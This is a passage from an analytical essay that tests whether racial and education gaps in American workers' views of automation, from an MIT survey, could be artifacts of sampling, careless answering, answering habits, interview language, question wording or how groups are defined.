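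Probability-based panels have a different weakness, which is that many people decline to join and many members skip individual surveys. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) reports that response rates are low enough to raise concerns about large biases even after weighting. Pew found that such panels contain too many politically and civically engaged people. If an error makes the positive share 4 points too high and the negative share 4 points too low, the net score is 8 points too high. But such errors affect the racial gap only if the Black and Hispanic workers who join panels are unusual in a different way from the white workers who do.

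### Screening out careless answers

Researchers who have to use opt-in samples can remove some bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three methods on 11,114 people Pew had surveyed just after the 2024 election.

Trap questions worked best relative to the number of people they removed. Pew asked whether respondents had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had), served on a rare type of icebreaker, used an invented social network or received money from an agency that closed in 1920. After Pew removed the 18% who said yes to any of these, the share of Hispanic respondents who agreed with almost everything fell from 13% to 2% or less. An automated screening service did nearly as well but rejected almost half of the sample. Matching respondents to voter records made the data worse, because nearly half of the respondents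 declined to give a name and address, and most of those who declined were honest.

Careless respondents also tend to choose whichever answer is listed first. Before screening, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 12 points among Hispanic respondents, 8 among Black respondents and 6 among white respondents. Screening with trap questions reduced these effects to 5, 4 and 3 points. The direction of the error therefore depends on the order of the answers. If the MIT scale had started with "negative", careless answers would have made Hispanic and Black workers look too pessimistic. Pollsters can cancel most of this error by reversing the scale for a random half of the sample.

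### Habits of answering

People who answer carefully may still use the same scale in different ways. Some tend to agree with any statement (*acquiescence*), some prefer the ends of the scale and some stay in the middle. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of health surveys, links all three habits to people from more collectivist cultures, including American racial and ethnic minorities, and warns that they can produce false differences between groups on five-point scales. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to families and gender roles, also notes that acquiescence is more common among older and less educated people.

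The American Staffing Association's 2023 poll looks vulnerable to acquiescence bias. Black workers were more likely than white workers to say both that automation threatened their job and that it was good for workers, but the same pattern would appear if they were more inclined to agree with any survey statement. The poll therefore supports the MIT result less strongly than it first seems to.

The MIT question asked workers to rate the impact from negative to positive, rather than to agree or disagree with a statement. The net score counts a 4 and a 5 alike, so a preference for the extreme over the moderate positive answer doesn't affect it. Avoiding the middle answer does affect it, but adjusting for that would widen the gap between Black and white workers without college. By the earlier estimates, 48% of the white workers were neutral about job security, compared with 42% of the Black workers.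 If 6 points' worth of neutral white workers had instead split between positive and negative in the same proportions as the other white workers, the white net score would have fallen from −8 to −9.

A habit of choosing the favorable end of the scale is harder to rule out. If it raised a group's net scores equally on every aspect of the job, and white workers weren't truly more optimistic on any of them, it could add no more than the group's smallest gap in the table above. That is 8 points for Black workers without college and 4 for Hispanic workers without college, which would leave gaps of 14 and 19 on job security. A harsher test is to count each group's whole average lead over white workers as habit. The average lead is 13 points for Black workers without college and about 15 for Hispanic ones, so their leads on job security would shrink to 9 and 8. That is surely too harsh, because it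 assumes that real optimism can't extend to the whole job, but it shows that habit could account for a good part of the gap, though not for how the gap varies across aspects of the job.

The case for a general habit is weaker among graduates, because Hispanic graduates were not ahead of white graduates on every aspect.

A habit of giving favorable answers can't explain the education pattern either. If less educated workers had this habit, they would score higher on everything, but white workers without college scored 19 points below white graduates on upward mobility. The habit would also mean that the true education gap on upward mobility was even larger, and that less educated workers' small lead on job security was smaller or didn't exist.

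Such answering habits are more likely to distort the importance ratings. With the appendix columns shifted, Black workers without college were 19 points more likely than white workers without college to call upward mobility important. But they rated everything higher, by about 9 points on average, so the gap relative to each group's own average is 10 points.

### Interview language

The language of the survey could affect how Hispanic workers answer. Studies of American patient surveys have found mixed results on the effect of language. *How responding in Spanish affects CAHPS results* describes some studies in which Hispanic patients gave more positive answers than white patients and others in which they gave less positive ones. In one study, answers in English were more positive than answers in Spanish on seven of nine questions.

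Pollsters often interview few people in Spanish. The Heldrich Center survey of November 2023 had 26 Spanish interviews out of 1,038. Armstrong and colleagues don't report whether Americans could answer their survey in Spanish. If they could, and a quarter of the Hispanic workers without college did so, the group's score would move by 5 points if answering in Spanish shifted each person's score by 20. If they couldn't, the survey missed workers who speak little English, which is probably the bigger problem. Neither possibility affects the results for Black workers. Pollsters could measure the effect of language by randomly giving bilingual workers the English or Spanish version.

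### Whether the scale measures the same thing

Researchers can test whether two groups use a scale in the same way if they have asked several questions about the same attitude. A simple model of each answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + chance

Here *b* is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and *a* is the answer someone with an average attitude would give. If *a* is 0.2 higher in one group, that group will score 0.2 higher even when its attitudes are the same. Comparing averages is safe only if *a* and *b* are each the same across groups, which is called measurement invariance.

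Few surveys of automation test for invariance, meaning whether their questions measure the same thing in different groups. Roll, De Witte and Wang (2023), in *Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)*, tested their questions by sex, age and occupational position among 1,373 British employees, but not by race or education. Armstrong and colleagues report no such test, and they asked only one question about automation's impact on each worker's own job security, so invariance can't be tested for that aspect alone.

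An alternative is to have everyone rate the same invented case. Suppose a survey described Ann, a payroll clerk with new software, and asked how the software would affect her job security. If Black workers rated Ann's prospects 15 points higher than white workers did, much of their optimism about their own jobs would probably come from how they use the scale or how they view technology in general. If both groups rated Ann alike, the difference in how they rate their own jobs would have to come from their own situations.

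Answers about plain facts also contain errors that differ by race. *Race, Ethnicity and Measurement Error* reviews comparisons of the Census Bureau's major surveys with government records. These show larger errors for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, mostly because people don't report benefits they received. Pollsters weight their samples to figures from such surveys, including income figures. Income had almost no link to attitudes in the MIT data, so errors in the income figures probably do little harm.

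### What the question asks

Wording can change results by far more than the gaps between groups. In the October 2023 preview, 51% of Ipsos' respondents picked "decreased job security" from a list of effects that automation would have on their community and economy, and 3% picked "increased job security", for a net score of −48. Three months later, the American net score for workers' own job security was −5.

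The MIT survey contains a similar contrast between workers' expectations for jobs in general and for their own. Each worker saw pictures of one type of machine and said whether they agreed that it would displace jobs. Of those who saw Pepper, a friendly-looking humanoid robot, 57% agreed and 18% disagreed. For a mobile warehouse-style robot, the figures were 38% and 30%. Only 27% of workers expected automation to harm their own job security. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a picture of a robot brings the public debate about lost jobs to mind. The question about the pictured machine also covered anyone's job, and people tend to agree with statements in agree/disagree questions.

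Even questions about a worker's own future can measure different fears. Roll and colleagues distinguish a job, which is work for one employer, from an occupation, which is a trade someone could practice elsewhere. A waiter who loses his job can look for another restaurant, but if restaurants stop needing waiters, he has to learn a new trade. They also distinguish the fear that an occupation will disappear, which 17.2% of their British sample reported, from the fear that its tasks will change significantly, which 45.3% reported.

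The MIT question about "your job security" could refer to a worker's tasks, job or occupation. A payroll clerk who expects to keep her job until she retires at 65 might call it secure, even if she is sure that her occupation is disappearing. The Rutgers survey asked workers to rate the possibility that "my job/occupation" would be eliminated, which covers both. The wording could easily change the education gap, because graduates may answer a vague question with changing tasks in mind, while other workers think of disappearing jobs.

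The answer format also affects the results. Baruffini (2019), in *Perceptions of Job Insecurity in Switzerland*, followed 5,056 people who answered two questions between 2007 and 2013. About 10% counted as insecure when they chose from labels running from "very secure" to "very insecure", compared with 17% to 18% when they rated their risk of unemployment in the next 12 months from 0 to 10. The two questions cover slightly different topics, but vague labels are part of the problem. If people interpret "a bit insecure" differently depending on their race or education, the labels can create a gap where none exists. Separate percent-chance questions about the job and the occupation would avoid most of these problems.

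### Who is in each group

The "other" category can't support any conclusion. Its non-college group has 113 workers, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points in a comparison with white workers. Splitting those 113 into Asian Americans, American Indians and everyone else would leave a few dozen people in each group. The category probably also includes people of more than one race, so some workers who consider themselves Black will be missing from the Black group. Interviewing extra people from small groups, or combining several years of the same survey, would reduce these margins of error.

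Moving people with some college across the education line can change a result completely. Imagine three equally large groups with invented net scores:

| Education | Net score |
|---|---|
| High school or less | 4 |
| Some college | −12 |
| Bachelor's degree | −6 |

If workers with some college are counted as non-college, the non-college group scores −4 and the college group −6, so education seems to matter little. If they are counted as college, the scores are 4 and −9, and less educated workers look far more optimistic. Publishing results for each education level separately would solve this problem with no drawback, at least for white workers, who are numerous enough.

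The published tables also don't separate immigrants from people born in the United States. Immigrants may compare their jobs with work in another country, and may hold foreign degrees that American employers don't recognize. If immigrants are more hopeful about technology, a group with many immigrants will look more hopeful even if its American-born members have the same views as white workers. This could affect the Hispanic result more than the Black one, which researchers could check by asking respondents where they were born.

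A survey of workers also leaves out people who are out of work, including those who lost their jobs to automation. In June 2026, Ipsos found that unemployed people were more likely than those in work to feel that AI was already harming their line of work. Black workers lose jobs more often and have more trouble finding new ones, so leaving out the unemployed probably makes Black workers look too optimistic compared with white workers. But the effect is limited. If 8% of Black and 4% of white workers without college were unemployed, and all of them expected automation to harm job security, including them would lower the Black net score from 14 to about 5 and the white one from −8 to about −12. The gap would shrink from 22 points to about 17.
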